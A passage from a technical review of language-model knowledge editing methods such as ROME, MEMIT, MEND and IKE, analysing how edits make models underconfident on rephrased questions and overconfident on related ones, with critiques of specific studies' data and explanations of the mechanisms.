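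A shallow edit can still be reliable in the sense used here. If a model gives the new answer to direct questions 78% of the time, with 78% confidence, its probabilities are reliable for those questions, regardless of what it has learned. They may not be reliable for other kinds of question.

### How editing researchers have responded

*Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, which shares several authors with the QAEdit study, offers the best reply to the criticism of edit success. It argues that earlier researchers used fine-tuning badly, training on each fact until the model memorised it before moving to the next, so later edits overwrote earlier ones. Its method, LocFT-BF, goes through the whole set of edits several times in small batches and changes only a small part of the model.

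Yang, Tang and colleagues tested it by having the edited models generate text freely. After 3,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3 8B Instruct, the method achieved 99.0% edit success on the original prompts, compared with 64.5% for AlphaEdit. After 100,000 edits to Qwen 2.5 72B, its edit success was 99.8%. So an editing method can score well under realistic conditions.

They also added an end-of-answer token to every edit target, for all the methods they compared. Earlier implementations had left this token out, so models learned the new answer without learning to stop after it. The omission probably explains part of the steep drop in the QAEdit study, and it is easy to fix.

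LocFT-BF was weaker on rephrased prompts, at 75.8% for zsRE on Llama and 57.6% for the 72-billion-parameter model. Yang, Tang and colleagues didn't report confidence or try negated, true-or-false or multiple-choice questions, so their results answer the criticism that scores are inflated but not the criticism that editing relies on shortcuts. Other editing researchers have also accepted the criticism about inflated scores. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) treats free writing as a core test because teacher forcing tends to overestimate what a model can produce.

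### Choices to fix before measuring the gap

- **Standard of truth.** Decide whether "correct" means matching the edit or matching the world. If it means the world, check the edit targets first.
- **Generation.** Let the model write its own answer, with the prompt and sampling settings that people will use.
- **End of the answer.** Decide where the answer stops, and compute confidence and accuracy over the same text.
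- **Marking.** Mark each whole answer right or wrong, list the accepted names, and check a sample of any automatic judge's decisions by hand.
- **Type of question.** Report direct, negated, true-or-false and multiple-choice questions separately, each with its own confidence and a score for the unedited model.

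## Comparing a model before and after editing

Most of the evidence that editing makes models underconfident comes from one experiment by Hasegawa and colleagues. They measured ten models before and after editing, using three editing methods, two sets of facts and two wordings of each question.

### The experiment

The ten models are the base and chat-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Base models have only learned to predict text, and chat-tuned models have had further training to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Hasegawa and colleagues edited every model with ROME, MEND and IKE, one method from each of the three families. They used the default settings in the EasyEdit toolkit, except for MEND on the Llama 3.2 models, where there were no defaults and they chose their own.

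For each fact, the researchers gave the unedited model the original prompt and a rephrased version, and counted the true answer as correct. They then used the original prompt to edit the model to give a false answer, repeated both prompts, and counted the false answer as correct. They apparently made one edit at a time, since they list multiple edits as future work.

Each model therefore has four results before editing and twelve after it, each from a single run.

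The results for Llama 3.2 3B with ROME, on rephrased WikiData-counterfact prompts, illustrate the shift towards underconfidence that the paper describes. The paper's tables don't include average confidence, but it equals accuracy plus MCS.

| | Accuracy | MCS | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before editing | 12.5% | −0.031 | 9.4% | 0.038 |
| After ROME | 67.3% | −0.157 | 51.6% | 0.157 |

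Editing with ROME raised the model's accuracy by 55 percentage points and its confidence by 42. After the edit, ECE and MCS had the same magnitude, so the model was underconfident at nearly every level of confidence.

The same is true of the other models. Average confidence on these prompts rose in all 20 comparisons that used ROME or IKE. "Underconfidence" here means that confidence rose less than accuracy, not that an edit lowered a model's confidence overall.

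### Rephrased prompts

On rephrased WikiData-counterfact prompts, MCS fell in 19 of the 20 comparisons with ROME or IKE. The exception was IKE on the base version of Llama 3 8B, where MCS rose from −0.123 to −0.108. The average fall was 0.11, which means confidence dropped 11 percentage points relative to accuracy.

ECE got worse in only 13 of the same 20 comparisons. The two counts differ because a model that starts out overconfident becomes better calibrated as its MCS falls towards zero. For example, IKE lowered the MCS of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct from +0.132 to +0.032, which cut its ECE from 0.132 to 0.057. In six of the seven comparisons where ECE improved, the model was overconfident before editing.

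The table gives the averages on these prompts for the five base models and the five chat-tuned ones.

| | MCS, base | MCS, chat-tuned | ECE, base | ECE, chat-tuned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before editing | −0.025 | +0.062 | 0.070 | 0.080 |
| ROME | −0.114 | −0.054 | 0.120 | 0.081 |
| IKE | −0.121 | −0.080 | 0.148 | 0.124 |
| MEND | +0.030 | +0.123 | 0.057 | 0.126 |

Results for ROME and IKE were similar on the other dataset, zsRE. On rephrased prompts, MCS fell in 18 of 20 comparisons and ECE got worse in 16. All four improvements in ECE occurred in the chat-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5, which had been overconfident by 16 to 18 points before editing.

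Hasegawa and colleagues conclude that editing may worsen calibration, "regardless of the methods, datasets, or models", when a question requires the model to understand its meaning. The "may" is warranted, because calibration improved in about a third of the comparisons on WikiData-counterfact. Their claim about the direction of miscalibration is better supported than their claim that editing makes it worse.

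### Original prompts and failed edits

Calibration usually improved when the prompt used the exact wording of the edit. On WikiData-counterfact's original prompts, ECE fell in 17 of the 20 comparisons with ROME or IKE, while MCS fell in only 12. All eight increases in MCS came from the four base models other than Qwen. Those four had been underconfident by 6 to 14 points before editing, and their MCS moved closer to zero. The title *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models* is therefore too broad, because for most of the base models, editing has this effect only when the question is rephrased.

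Confidence on the original wording can be very high. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that edit targets had a probability above 99% after editing with ROME, compared with about 60% for answers to facts the model already knew. In one case, an edit replaced "Microsoft" with "Apple", and "Apple" then had a probability of 0.992. In the experiment of Hasegawa and colleagues, rephrasing the prompts lowered ROME's average confidence over the ten models from 87% to 48%, a larger drop than the fall in accuracy from 90% to 57%.

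MEND behaved differently, mainly because its edits often failed. On rephrased WikiData-counterfact prompts, its accuracy ranged from 1% to 48%, and eight of the ten models were overconfident. Llama 2 7B became overconfident because its accuracy fell from 18% to 8% while its average confidence stayed at 15%. It probably kept giving many of its old answers, which now counted as wrong. In other models, including Llama 3 8B Instruct, MEND raised confidence without a matching gain in accuracy.

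On zsRE, where MEND worked much better, the pattern reversed. Accuracy on rephrased prompts was between 40% and 84%, MCS fell for all ten models, and eight of them ended up underconfident. IKE reached at least 92% accuracy on rephrased zsRE prompts with every model except Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, which reached only 42% and was overconfident by 20 points. Whether an edited model is overconfident seems to depend more on whether the edits work than on which method makes them.

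This link is partly arithmetic, because a model that is nearly always right has little room to be overconfident. But that can't explain the results for ROME on rephrased WikiData-counterfact prompts. No model answered more than 69% of these prompts correctly, so each model could have been overconfident by at least 31 points. Nine of the ten models were underconfident instead, seven of them by more than 8 points.

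### Chat-tuned models

Hasegawa and colleagues also report that chat-tuned models are more overconfident than base models, and that this can cancel the effect of editing. They attribute the difference to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce replies people prefer.

On rephrased WikiData-counterfact prompts, the chat-tuned version had the higher MCS in all five pairs, both before editing and after ROME. After IKE, it had the higher MCS in only three pairs. The two versions had the same score in the Llama 3.2 pair, and the chat-tuned version was more underconfident in the Llama 3 8B pair, at −0.158 against −0.108.

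Editing reduced Llama 2 7B Chat's overconfidence from 10.4 points to 3.0 with ROME and 1.0 with IKE, and its ECE fell by more than a third with both methods. Llama 3 8B Instruct shifted in the same direction, but it began only 3.8 points overconfident and became underconfident by 8.6 points with ROME and 15.8 with IKE. This raised its ECE from 0.051 to 0.089 with ROME and 0.158 with IKE.

Judging by the averages in the table, chat-tuning does not reduce the shift. With ROME, MCS fell by 0.116 in the chat-tuned models and by 0.089 in the base models. The chat-tuned models finished closer to zero because they started higher. Their average ECE was about the same after ROME as before, whereas the base models' average ECE rose from 0.070 to 0.120. Anyone editing a chat-tuned model would have to measure its overconfidence first to know whether an edit will correct it or overcorrect it.

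### What preference training does to calibration

Newer work also finds that chat-tuned models are worse calibrated, but it shows that the cause is broader than RLHF. Chat-tuning usually has several stages. Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token training on examples of good replies. Preference training then teaches the model to favour better replies over worse ones, through either RLHF or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of replies without a separate reward model. Some developers add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check.

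Mistral 7B Instruct may have had only supervised fine-tuning. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) describes fine-tuning it on public instruction datasets as a "simple and preliminary demonstration" and mentions no preference training. Before editing, the Instruct model was overconfident by 5.3 points on rephrased WikiData-counterfact prompts, while the base model was underconfident by 1.5. At least for this pair, the label "RLHF version" is probably wrong, and something other than RLHF probably raised the model's confidence.

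Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and chat-tuned versions of six models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on the multiple-choice test MMLU. They also separated the effect of chat-tuning from that of the chat format, the markers that divide a conversation into user and assistant turns. Average ECE was 0.062 for the base models, 0.193 for the chat-tuned models with a plain prompt, and 0.220 for the chat-tuned models in the chat format. Chat-tuning raised average accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, so the loss of calibration didn't come from a loss of knowledge.

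The chat format adds overconfidence partly because it presents the answer as the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answer either as their own earlier reply or as part of the user's message, then asked whether it was correct. The probability of "true" was 16 points higher, on average, when the answer appeared as the model's own. The example prompts in Hasegawa and colleagues' editing experiment are plain text. If they used no chat format, an edited model could be somewhat less underconfident in a chat product than in their tables.

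Neither of these comparisons shows which stage of chat-tuning harms calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory that points to the preference stage. Suppose a model is right only 60% of the time when it gives an answer 70% of its probability. It could then reduce its next-token training loss by giving such answers slightly less probability. If that correction is easy to learn, ordinary training should already have made it, so a base model should be roughly calibrated. The same reasoning applies to supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same loss. DPO and reinforcement learning optimise different objectives, so the theory gives no reason to expect confidence to match accuracy after either.

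Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question and measured a model's confidence as the share of answers with the most common meaning. Across more than 650 combinations of model, dataset and answer style, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly. The chat-tuned models were often miscalibrated, and typically overconfident. One comparison used Mistral 7B v0.1, the same base model as the editing experiment. The version trained only with supervised fine-tuning stayed fairly well calibrated, but the version further trained with DPO did not.

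Those two versions differed in training data as well as method. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trains Qwen3 4B with several methods on identical data. Supervised fine-tuning produced well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning made calibration worse. However, the rejected reply in each DPO pair was a randomly chosen wrong label or, for mathematics and trivia questions, an empty string. Real preference data contains subtler contrasts and might have a different effect.

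*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed the public Tülu 3 version of Llama 3.1 8B through every training stage and counted the errors it made with high confidence. There were 621 after DPO and 852 after RLVR, 13.7 times as many as in the base model. The paper reports that the increase began with supervised fine-tuning, although the later stages added most of it. A count of confident errors doesn't measure calibration, because it will rise if a model becomes more confident about everything, even if the model was underconfident to begin with. But the order of the stages fits the other two studies.

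Preference training is thus the best-supported cause of overconfidence in chat-tuned models generally. The editing experiment adds little evidence for this, since it compares finished models without separating the training stages. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also mention benchmarks, which affect every training stage. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so developers who tune for benchmark scores reward confident guessing.

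Chat-tuning may also make a model more sensitive to wording, which would affect edits directly. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the base version of Llama 2 was already well calibrated on single paraphrases of a question, while the chat version's answers varied more with the phrasing. After ROME, both versions of Llama 2 7B got about 93% of the original WikiData-counterfact prompts right, but on rephrased prompts the base version got 53% and the chat version 40%. The chat version was also less accurate on rephrased prompts after ROME in three of the other four base-chat pairs, though not in the Mistral pair.

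### Problems with the before-and-after comparison

Qwen 2.5 is the most obvious weak point in the editing experiment. Both versions scored 0.000 before editing, on both datasets and with both wordings. They couldn't be underconfident with a score of zero, so any underconfidence after editing was bound to appear as a shift. The zeros are also hard to believe, given that Llama 2 7B got 32% of the original WikiData-counterfact prompts right. A fault in how the software matched Qwen's answers seems more likely than Qwen getting every prompt wrong, though Hasegawa and colleagues don't discuss it.

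The two largest falls in MCS on rephrased WikiData-counterfact prompts were in Qwen models, but the finding doesn't depend on them. With both Qwen versions excluded, MCS still fell in 15 of 16 comparisons, by an average of 0.096 instead of 0.111, and ECE worsened in 12 of 16.

Low accuracy before editing is a wider problem, however. On rephrased zsRE prompts, no unedited model got more than 10.5% right, so none could have been underconfident by more than 10.5 points. In 12 of the 20 zsRE comparisons, the model edited with ROME or IKE was more underconfident than the unedited one could have been. The same is true of 6 of the 20 WikiData-counterfact comparisons, including the worked example, in which Llama 3.2 3B had 12.5% accuracy before editing. Its MCS could not have been below −0.125 then, and after ROME it was −0.157. Some of the measured fall therefore reflects the limit that low accuracy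 placed on how underconfident the unedited models could be.

The two measurements also concern different kinds of answer. The measurement before editing covers what a model learned in training, which was not enough for most of these questions, while the one after editing covers false facts just inserted into the model. *知識編集が confidence calibrationへ与える影響*, an earlier paper in Japanese by the same team, shows how different the two sets of answers are.

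長谷川, 坂井 and colleagues (2025) plotted accuracy against confidence for the Llama 2 pair on rephrased WikiData-counterfact prompts. Before editing, 459 of Llama 2 7B's 837 answers had a confidence below 10%, and its ECE was low mostly because its confidence was rightly low. ROME moved many answers into the higher confidence groups, and accuracy within the groups generally rose too. So at the same confidence, an answer about an edited fact was more likely to be right than an answer about an ordinary one. This comparison is more informative than the change in MCS because it doesn't depend on how many questions the model could answer before editing.

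This still doesn't prove that editing caused the underconfidence. Perhaps these models would be equally underconfident about any fact they get right 60% of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues provide some evidence against this. They found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error among base models that answered directly, so higher accuracy alone shouldn't create a gap between confidence and accuracy. But they compared whole models rather than easy and hard questions within one model. They also added up the probabilities of different wordings of an answer, whereas Hasegawa and colleagues scored a single string of tokens. A better control would be a set of unedited facts that the same model answers about as accurately as the edited ones, scored in the same way.

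The tables also show signs of copying errors. For IKE on rephrased WikiData-counterfact prompts, the two Llama 3.2 models have identical accuracy, ECE, ACE and MCS to three decimal places. Their ECE on the original prompts differs by a factor of four, so one set is probably a duplicate. MEND's scores for Mistral 7B on rephrased prompts are the same as those for Mistral 7B Instruct on original prompts. On zsRE, ROME on Llama 3 8B Instruct has an MCS of −0.074 and an ECE of 0.038 on the original prompts, which is impossible because MCS can't exceed ECE in magnitude. The same −0.074 appears beside it for the rephrased prompts.

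These errors matter for single cells, and especially for the comparison between base and chat-tuned Llama 3.2, but neither they nor chance can produce the overall pattern. If the errors before and after editing were unrelated, a change in MCS of about 0.03 would exceed sampling noise on WikiData-counterfact. Of the 19 falls on rephrased prompts, 17 were larger than that. The other two came from ROME on the base versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and the single rise was also within the noise.

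The direction of the result is fairly certain for successful edits and rephrased questions, as long as accuracy means producing the edit target in this kind of short test. The size of the shift is much less certain, and so is the claim that editing itself causes it. Hasegawa and colleagues suggest that nothing in editing methods pushes the target's probability higher once it ranks first, but they acknowledge having no theoretical account. Their equipment also limited them to models of up to 8 billion parameters, which was already small in 2025.

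### The search for a replication

No independent replication seems to exist yet. The Japanese paper doesn't count as one because its figures for the Llama 2 pair are nearly the same as those in the later, ten-model version. For example, it reports 52.8% accuracy for ROME on rephrased prompts, and the later version reports 52.9%. The Japanese paper appeared in March 2025, eight months earlier, and listed other models, methods and datasets as future work. The later version added models and a dataset but kept the same three methods.

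Anand's *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* comes closest in its measurements and describes its results as compatible with the underconfidence finding. But its ECE figures come from MMLU questions unrelated to the edits. For Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, ECE was 0.296 before editing and between 0.311 and 0.340 after 1,000 MEMIT edits, depending on their order. Random weight changes of matching size gave 0.286 to 0.313. ECE has no sign, so these figures don't show whether the model became more or less confident relative to its accuracy.

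Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also apply measures of uncertainty to edited models in *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification*, but they study instability rather than the gap between confidence and accuracy.

Qiu and colleagues argue that ordinary editing makes a model overconfident on questions with several defensible answers, because training it on one answer lowers the probability of the others. If 60% of doctors would give one diagnosis and 40% another, an edit that moves nearly all the probability to the first makes the model overconfident by about 40 points. This doesn't contradict the underconfidence found on rephrased factual questions, where only the edit target counts as correct, but it does mean that an edited model can't be expected to be underconfident on every kind of question.

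## Why editing makes confidence too high or too low

An edit raises the probability of one answer to one prompt and affects other prompts only as a side effect. The model can therefore be too unsure of the new answer when someone rephrases the question, and too sure of it when the question is about something else. The mechanism is easiest to follow in methods such as ROME, which locate and change particular weights, because they work in two steps with explicit objectives.

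### The two steps of a located edit

The first step leaves the weights alone. To make DiCaprio Syrian, Meng and colleagues run the model on the edit's prompt but replace the output of one feed-forward layer, at the last token of his name, with a trial vector $z$. Gradient descent then adjusts $z$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log P_z(\text{Syria} \mid x_j + p) \;+\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P_z(\cdot \mid p') \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid p')\bigr)$$

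Here $p$ is the original prompt, and each $x_j$ is a short random passage placed in front of it so that the edit also works in the middle of a text. The first term shrinks as "Syria" becomes more probable. The second is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It penalises changes to the model's predictions after the prompt $p'$, "Leonardo DiCaprio is a", so that the model still describes him as an actor. The best vector found is $v_*$.

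The second step changes the weights. The edited matrix $\hat{W}$ should return $v_*$ when it receives DiCaprio's key $k_*$, and should otherwise behave like the original matrix $W_0$. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, write the general objective as

$$L(\hat{W}) = \lambda \sum_{i} \bigl\lVert \hat{W}k_i - W_0 k_i \bigr\rVert^2 + \sum_{j} \bigl\lVert \hat{W}k_*^{(j)} - v_*^{(j)} \bigr\rVert^2$$

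The first sum covers keys from other text, the second covers the edits, and $\lambda$ sets their balance. This least-squares problem has an exact solution, so it needs no gradient descent. MEMIT uses the objective in this form, AlphaEdit adds its restriction on the direction of the change, and ROME replaces the second sum with the requirement that $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$.

Neither objective includes a term for accuracy or calibration. The second uses only vectors. The first includes a probability, but its first term always falls as that probability rises, from 0.92 when "Syria" has probability 0.40 to 0.05 at 0.95 and zero at 1. Pretraining minimises the same kind of loss and still tends to produce calibrated models, because its text contains different continuations in different proportions. An edit supplies only one answer, so there are no proportions to learn. An editing method that targets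 a probability below 1 has to include that target in its objective, as Qiu and colleagues do by matching the model's probabilities to a chosen distribution over several answers.

The two-step recipe was still standard in late 2026. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026) observes that most research concerns the weight change, while constructing target vectors remains "much less explored". *KLOD* (2026) tries to preserve the relative probabilities of the other tokens, but it too aims to make the edit target more probable.

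### How probable edited facts become

Gupta and colleagues compared the probabilities that models assign to facts learned in pretraining and to facts inserted by editing. They averaged the results across 1,000 CounterFact edits, made with a batch size of one. EMMET is a version of ROME that can also write facts in batches.

| Model | Facts from pretraining | Edited with EMMET | Edited with MEMIT | Edited with AlphaEdit |
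|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.39 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

The paper's text gives an average of 98–99% for methods such as AlphaEdit and EMMET, but AlphaEdit reached that level only on GPT-2 XL. Every method still made edited facts more probable than facts from pretraining, and *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* found the same for ROME.

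Gupta and colleagues call these high probabilities overfitting, which may explain why repeated editing damages a model. But the high probabilities don't necessarily mean the model is overconfident, because ROME's success rate on the original prompt is often about 98%.

The figures for pretraining facts aren't a good standard either, because they probably cover only facts that the model recalled correctly. Meng and colleagues found that unedited GPT-2 XL gave CounterFact's true answers, on average, only 4.8 percentage points more probability than the false ones. If the true answers averaged 39% over the whole dataset, the false ones would average about 34%, which seems too high for answers that Meng and colleagues chose for being unlikely. If the 39% covers only correct answers, it is low for that group, and the model would be badly underconfident in successful edits if it matched that figure.

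MEMIT's lower figures may come partly from the second step, which only has to bring the layer's output close to $v_*$. Baghel, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing*, measured this shortfall by comparing the ideal internal state with the one the edited weights produced. After 1,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-2 XL, the edit target ranked first on 79% of the original prompts. They repeated both steps until the two states made the target almost equally probable, which took four rounds in total and raised the share to 99.7%.

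On rephrased prompts, however, the same repetition raised the share only from 22% to 36%. An inexact weight change can therefore weaken an edit, but correcting the weight change doesn't make the edit carry over to new wordings.

### High probability for the wrong question

In *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) describe how an edited model favours the edit target on any question that involves the same subject or relation, even when the target is the wrong answer. They call this overconfidence "editing overfit" and built a benchmark called EVOKE to measure it.

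Suppose an edit makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft. The subject test uses another question about Microsoft, such as when it was founded. The relation test uses a question about who founded a different company, such as Amazon. A multi-step question might be which university Microsoft's founder attended. The edit target, "Steve Jobs", is the wrong answer to all of these questions. The table shows the average probability of the edit target on such questions for GPT-J.

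| Test | Unedited | ROME | MEMIT | MEND |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Multi-step questions | 0.27% | 41.03% | 25.80% | 3.94% |
| Same subject, different relation | 0.63% | 54.15% | 33.45% | 12.09% |
| Same relation, different subject | 0.31% | 2.51% | 0.95% | 13.33% |

The difference between the last two rows fits how ROME and MEMIT work. They store the new value under a key computed from the subject's name, so any question about Microsoft can retrieve "Steve Jobs", while a question about Amazon produces a different key. The KL term does little to prevent this, since it covers only the prompt "Microsoft is a". MEND and fine-tuning learn from the whole prompt, and their edit targets also leaked through the relation. Plain fine-tuning gave the target an average probability of 56.46% on the relation test. MEND's lower figures on the other two tests are less reassuring than they look, because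 its edits often failed on rephrased prompts.

ROME raised the average probability of the right answer to the multi-step questions from 5.20% to 17.96%, so the model was making some use of the new fact. However, it raised the probability of the edit target much more.

Zhang and colleagues didn't compare confidence with accuracy, but their results imply a minimum level of overconfidence. The model's top answer must be at least as probable as the edit target, so average confidence on the subject test after ROME was at least 54%. The right answer was more probable than the edit target on only 6.8% of these questions, so accuracy was at most 6.8% and the model was overconfident by at least 47 percentage points. The same calculation gives at least 16 points for MEMIT on the subject test, 47 for fine-tuning on the relation test, and 6 for ROME on multi-step questions. These minimums are inferences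 that assume the software finds the most probable answer and accepts only the listed wording.

Accumulated edits may make editing overfit worse. Each layer of a model adds a vector to a running total, from which the model computes its prediction. Gupta and colleagues found that after 10,000 MEMIT edits to Llama 3 8B, the edited layers accounted for 85% of the combined length of these vectors. They argue that such layers override information from the rest of the model, which could include what the question is asking. But the growth of the edited layers' vectors can't be the original cause of editing overfit, since Zhang and colleagues found nearly as much overfit after single edits as after large batches.

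*Mitigating Heterogeneous Token Overfitting in LLM Knowledge Editing* later extended the finding by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on one new fact at a time and tracking its loss on correct answers, which is lower when those answers are more probable. As training continued, the loss kept falling on rephrased questions, but on questions that required reasoning from the new fact, it fell at first and then rose above its starting level. The paper attributes this rise to training every token equally hard. The model hardly needs to learn "Trump" after "Donald", for example, but the usual loss keeps pushing that probability up.

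*REACT* (2025) gives a basketball example of the same bias. After an edit moves Luka Dončić to the Lakers, a model asked who he plays with may answer "Lakers" instead of naming a teammate. In October 2026, *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still used EVOKE to test newer methods. A month later, *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) listed the dependence on subjects among the field's open challenges. The figures in the table come from a 2021 model, so the effect may differ in size in current models, but researchers still treat the problem as unsolved.

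### Why rephrased questions produce underconfidence

Hasegawa and colleagues suggest a different explanation for the underconfidence they measured, which is that an editing method doesn't need to edit "too perfectly" once the edit target clearly ranks first.

In the original implementation of ROME, the first step ends when the loss falls to 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.95, or after 20 rounds of adjustment. It doesn't end when the new fact becomes the model's most probable answer. Gupta and colleagues tried stopping at that point as a fix, and facts edited with EMMET then had probabilities of 0.47 to 0.61 instead of 0.92 to 0.99.

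The measurements of Hasegawa and colleagues are also evidence against it. On WikiData-counterfact's original prompts, ROME produced an average confidence of 90% to 94% in eight of the ten models. The other two, both Mistral models, averaged 62% and 68% and were slightly overconfident.

A weaker version of the idea fits these prompts better. If gradient descent stops when confidence reaches about 95% and the edits work 98% or 99% of the time, the model will be a few points underconfident. The six Qwen and Llama 3 models were close to that, underconfident by 4.5 to 6.4 points. This is an inference that assumes the EasyEdit toolkit uses a similar stopping rule. It can't explain why average confidence was only 36% to 56% on rephrased prompts.

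Weaker transfer to new wordings is a better explanation for those. The random passages in the first step vary what comes before the prompt, but the prompt itself never changes. "Leonardo DiCaprio's country of citizenship is known as" differs from the original in two ways that could matter. The name now comes at the start, so its key isn't quite $k_*$ and the layer won't return exactly $v_*$. The later layers also have to turn that vector into "Syria" after words that gradient descent never used.

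Meng and colleagues found that after an edit, the new answer usually remained more probable than the old one when prompts were rephrased, but by a smaller margin. With ROME on GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more probable on 100% of original prompts and 96.4% of rephrased ones, but the average margin fell from 97.9 to 62.7 percentage points. On GPT-J, the new answer was still more probable on 99.1% of rephrased prompts, while the margin fell from 99.4 to 74.1 points. These win rates overstate accuracy because CounterFact's test only requires the new answer to be more probable than the old one.

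A little arithmetic shows why partial transfer would produce underconfidence. Write the probability of "Syria" as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a}}$$

where $a$ is its advantage over all other answers combined, on a logarithmic scale. A probability of 0.95 corresponds to an advantage of 2.9. If rephrasing removes two-thirds of that advantage, the probability drops to 0.73, and if it removes nearly all of it, the probability is just above 0.50. "Syria" still ranks first in both cases, because no other answer can have more than half. Confidence has fallen by up to 45 points with no loss of accuracy.

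If rephrasing weakens the edit further, the model eventually returns to the old answer and may give it with high confidence. The same mechanism then produces overconfidence, which would fit MEND's results on WikiData-counterfact.

The best reason to prefer this explanation is the result for IKE, which only adds text to the prompt and has no stopping rule or least-squares step. IKE also left most models close to calibrated on the original prompts and underconfident on rephrased ones. The way gradient descent ends can't explain this result, but a new fact having less influence when the question's wording doesn't match can explain it.

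This is still an inference, because none of these experiments tracked the edit target's probability and rank as the prompt was gradually reworded. Some of the gap could also come from scoring only one name for the country, since "is known as" makes a more formal name more likely. For ROME, a tester could insert $v_*$ directly while the model answers a rephrased prompt. If "Syria" became highly probable, the changed key would be the main problem. If it didn't, the problem would be how the later layers use the vector.

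Zhang and colleagues' experiments suggest that underconfidence and overconfidence after editing are linked. When they added rephrased versions of each fact to MEMIT's edits, the model did better on rephrased questions but worse on every test of editing overfit. Allowing larger weight changes during fine-tuning also improved results on rephrased questions and increased overfitting. Stronger edits may therefore reduce underconfidence where the edit target is the right answer and increase overconfidence where it is wrong.

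### Which error to expect

| Kind of question | Likely error | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, edit works | Slight underconfidence | Fairly strong for short answers, from direct measurement |
| Rephrased prompt, edit usually works | Underconfidence | Fairly strong on direction, but the cause is inferred |
| Rephrased prompt, edit usually fails | Overconfidence | Moderate, mostly from MEND on one dataset |
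| Same subject, different relation | Large overconfidence with ROME, less with MEMIT | Moderate: the minimums are large, but the models are old |
| Same relation, different subject | Little sign of a problem with ROME or MEMIT, large overconfidence with fine-tuning | Moderate, from the same old models |
| Multi-step question | Probably overconfidence | Weak: the minimum is only 6 points, for ROME on GPT-J |

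The first three rows come mainly from Hasegawa and colleagues and the last three from Zhang and colleagues. The two teams used different models and facts, and neither measured both confidence and accuracy on all six kinds of question after the same edits. Until someone does, lowering the confidence threshold is risky, even if only for questions about an edited subject. After the Microsoft edit, users would get more correct answers about who founded the company, but someone who asked when it was founded could get "Steve Jobs".

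## Testing rephrased questions and facts that were not edited

An edit can shift a model's probabilities without changing any answer that the usual tests check. Researchers have looked for such shifts by rewording a question to see how much the answers vary, and by asking the model about unedited facts.

### How much answers vary after one edit

*Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification*, by Gu and colleagues, opens with an example in which a Llama model was edited to reflect basketball player Klay Thompson's change of teams. The edit received perfect scores for edit success and locality. Before the edit, the model's output stated that Thompson's teammate Stephen Curry had played only for the Golden State Warriors. After the edit, its output credited Curry with a championship at the Toronto Raptors, a team he never played for.

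To measure this kind of instability, the researchers had a language model write six paraphrases of each question, ranging from a change of a word or two to deliberately florid prose. For example, one paraphrase of "What artist created Call the Doctor?" was "Which artist made Call the Doctor?", and another was a question about the "sonic architect" of an "auditory masterpiece". The model under test answered each version five times, using top-p sampling. Separate software then converted each answer into a vector, so that answers with similar meanings had similar vectors.

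Let $h_i^{(j)}$ be the vector for answer $i$ to paraphrase $j$, with $K = 5$ answers and $M = 6$ paraphrases, and let $\bar h^{(j)}$ be the average vector for that paraphrase. The variation within paraphrases is the average distance between an answer and its paraphrase's average. The variation across paraphrases is the average distance between the averages:

$$U_{\text{within}} = \frac{1}{MK}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\bigl\lVert h_i^{(j)} - \bar h^{(j)}\bigr\rVert, \qquad U_{\text{across}} = \frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{j<\ell}\bigl\lVert \bar h^{(j)} - \bar h^{(\ell)}\bigr\rVert$$

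Total uncertainty $U$ is the mean of the two, and the final score is its relative growth after the edit:

$$\Delta U = \frac{U_{\text{after}} - U_{\text{before}}}{U_{\text{before}}}$$

If $U$ rises from 0.40 to 0.60, for example, $\Delta U$ is 0.50. The table shows the results after single edits.

| Model | Method | zsRE | WikiData-recent | WikiData-counterfact |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 7B | ROME | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
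| Llama 2 7B | MEMIT | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | ROME | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MEMIT | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | AlphaEdit | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
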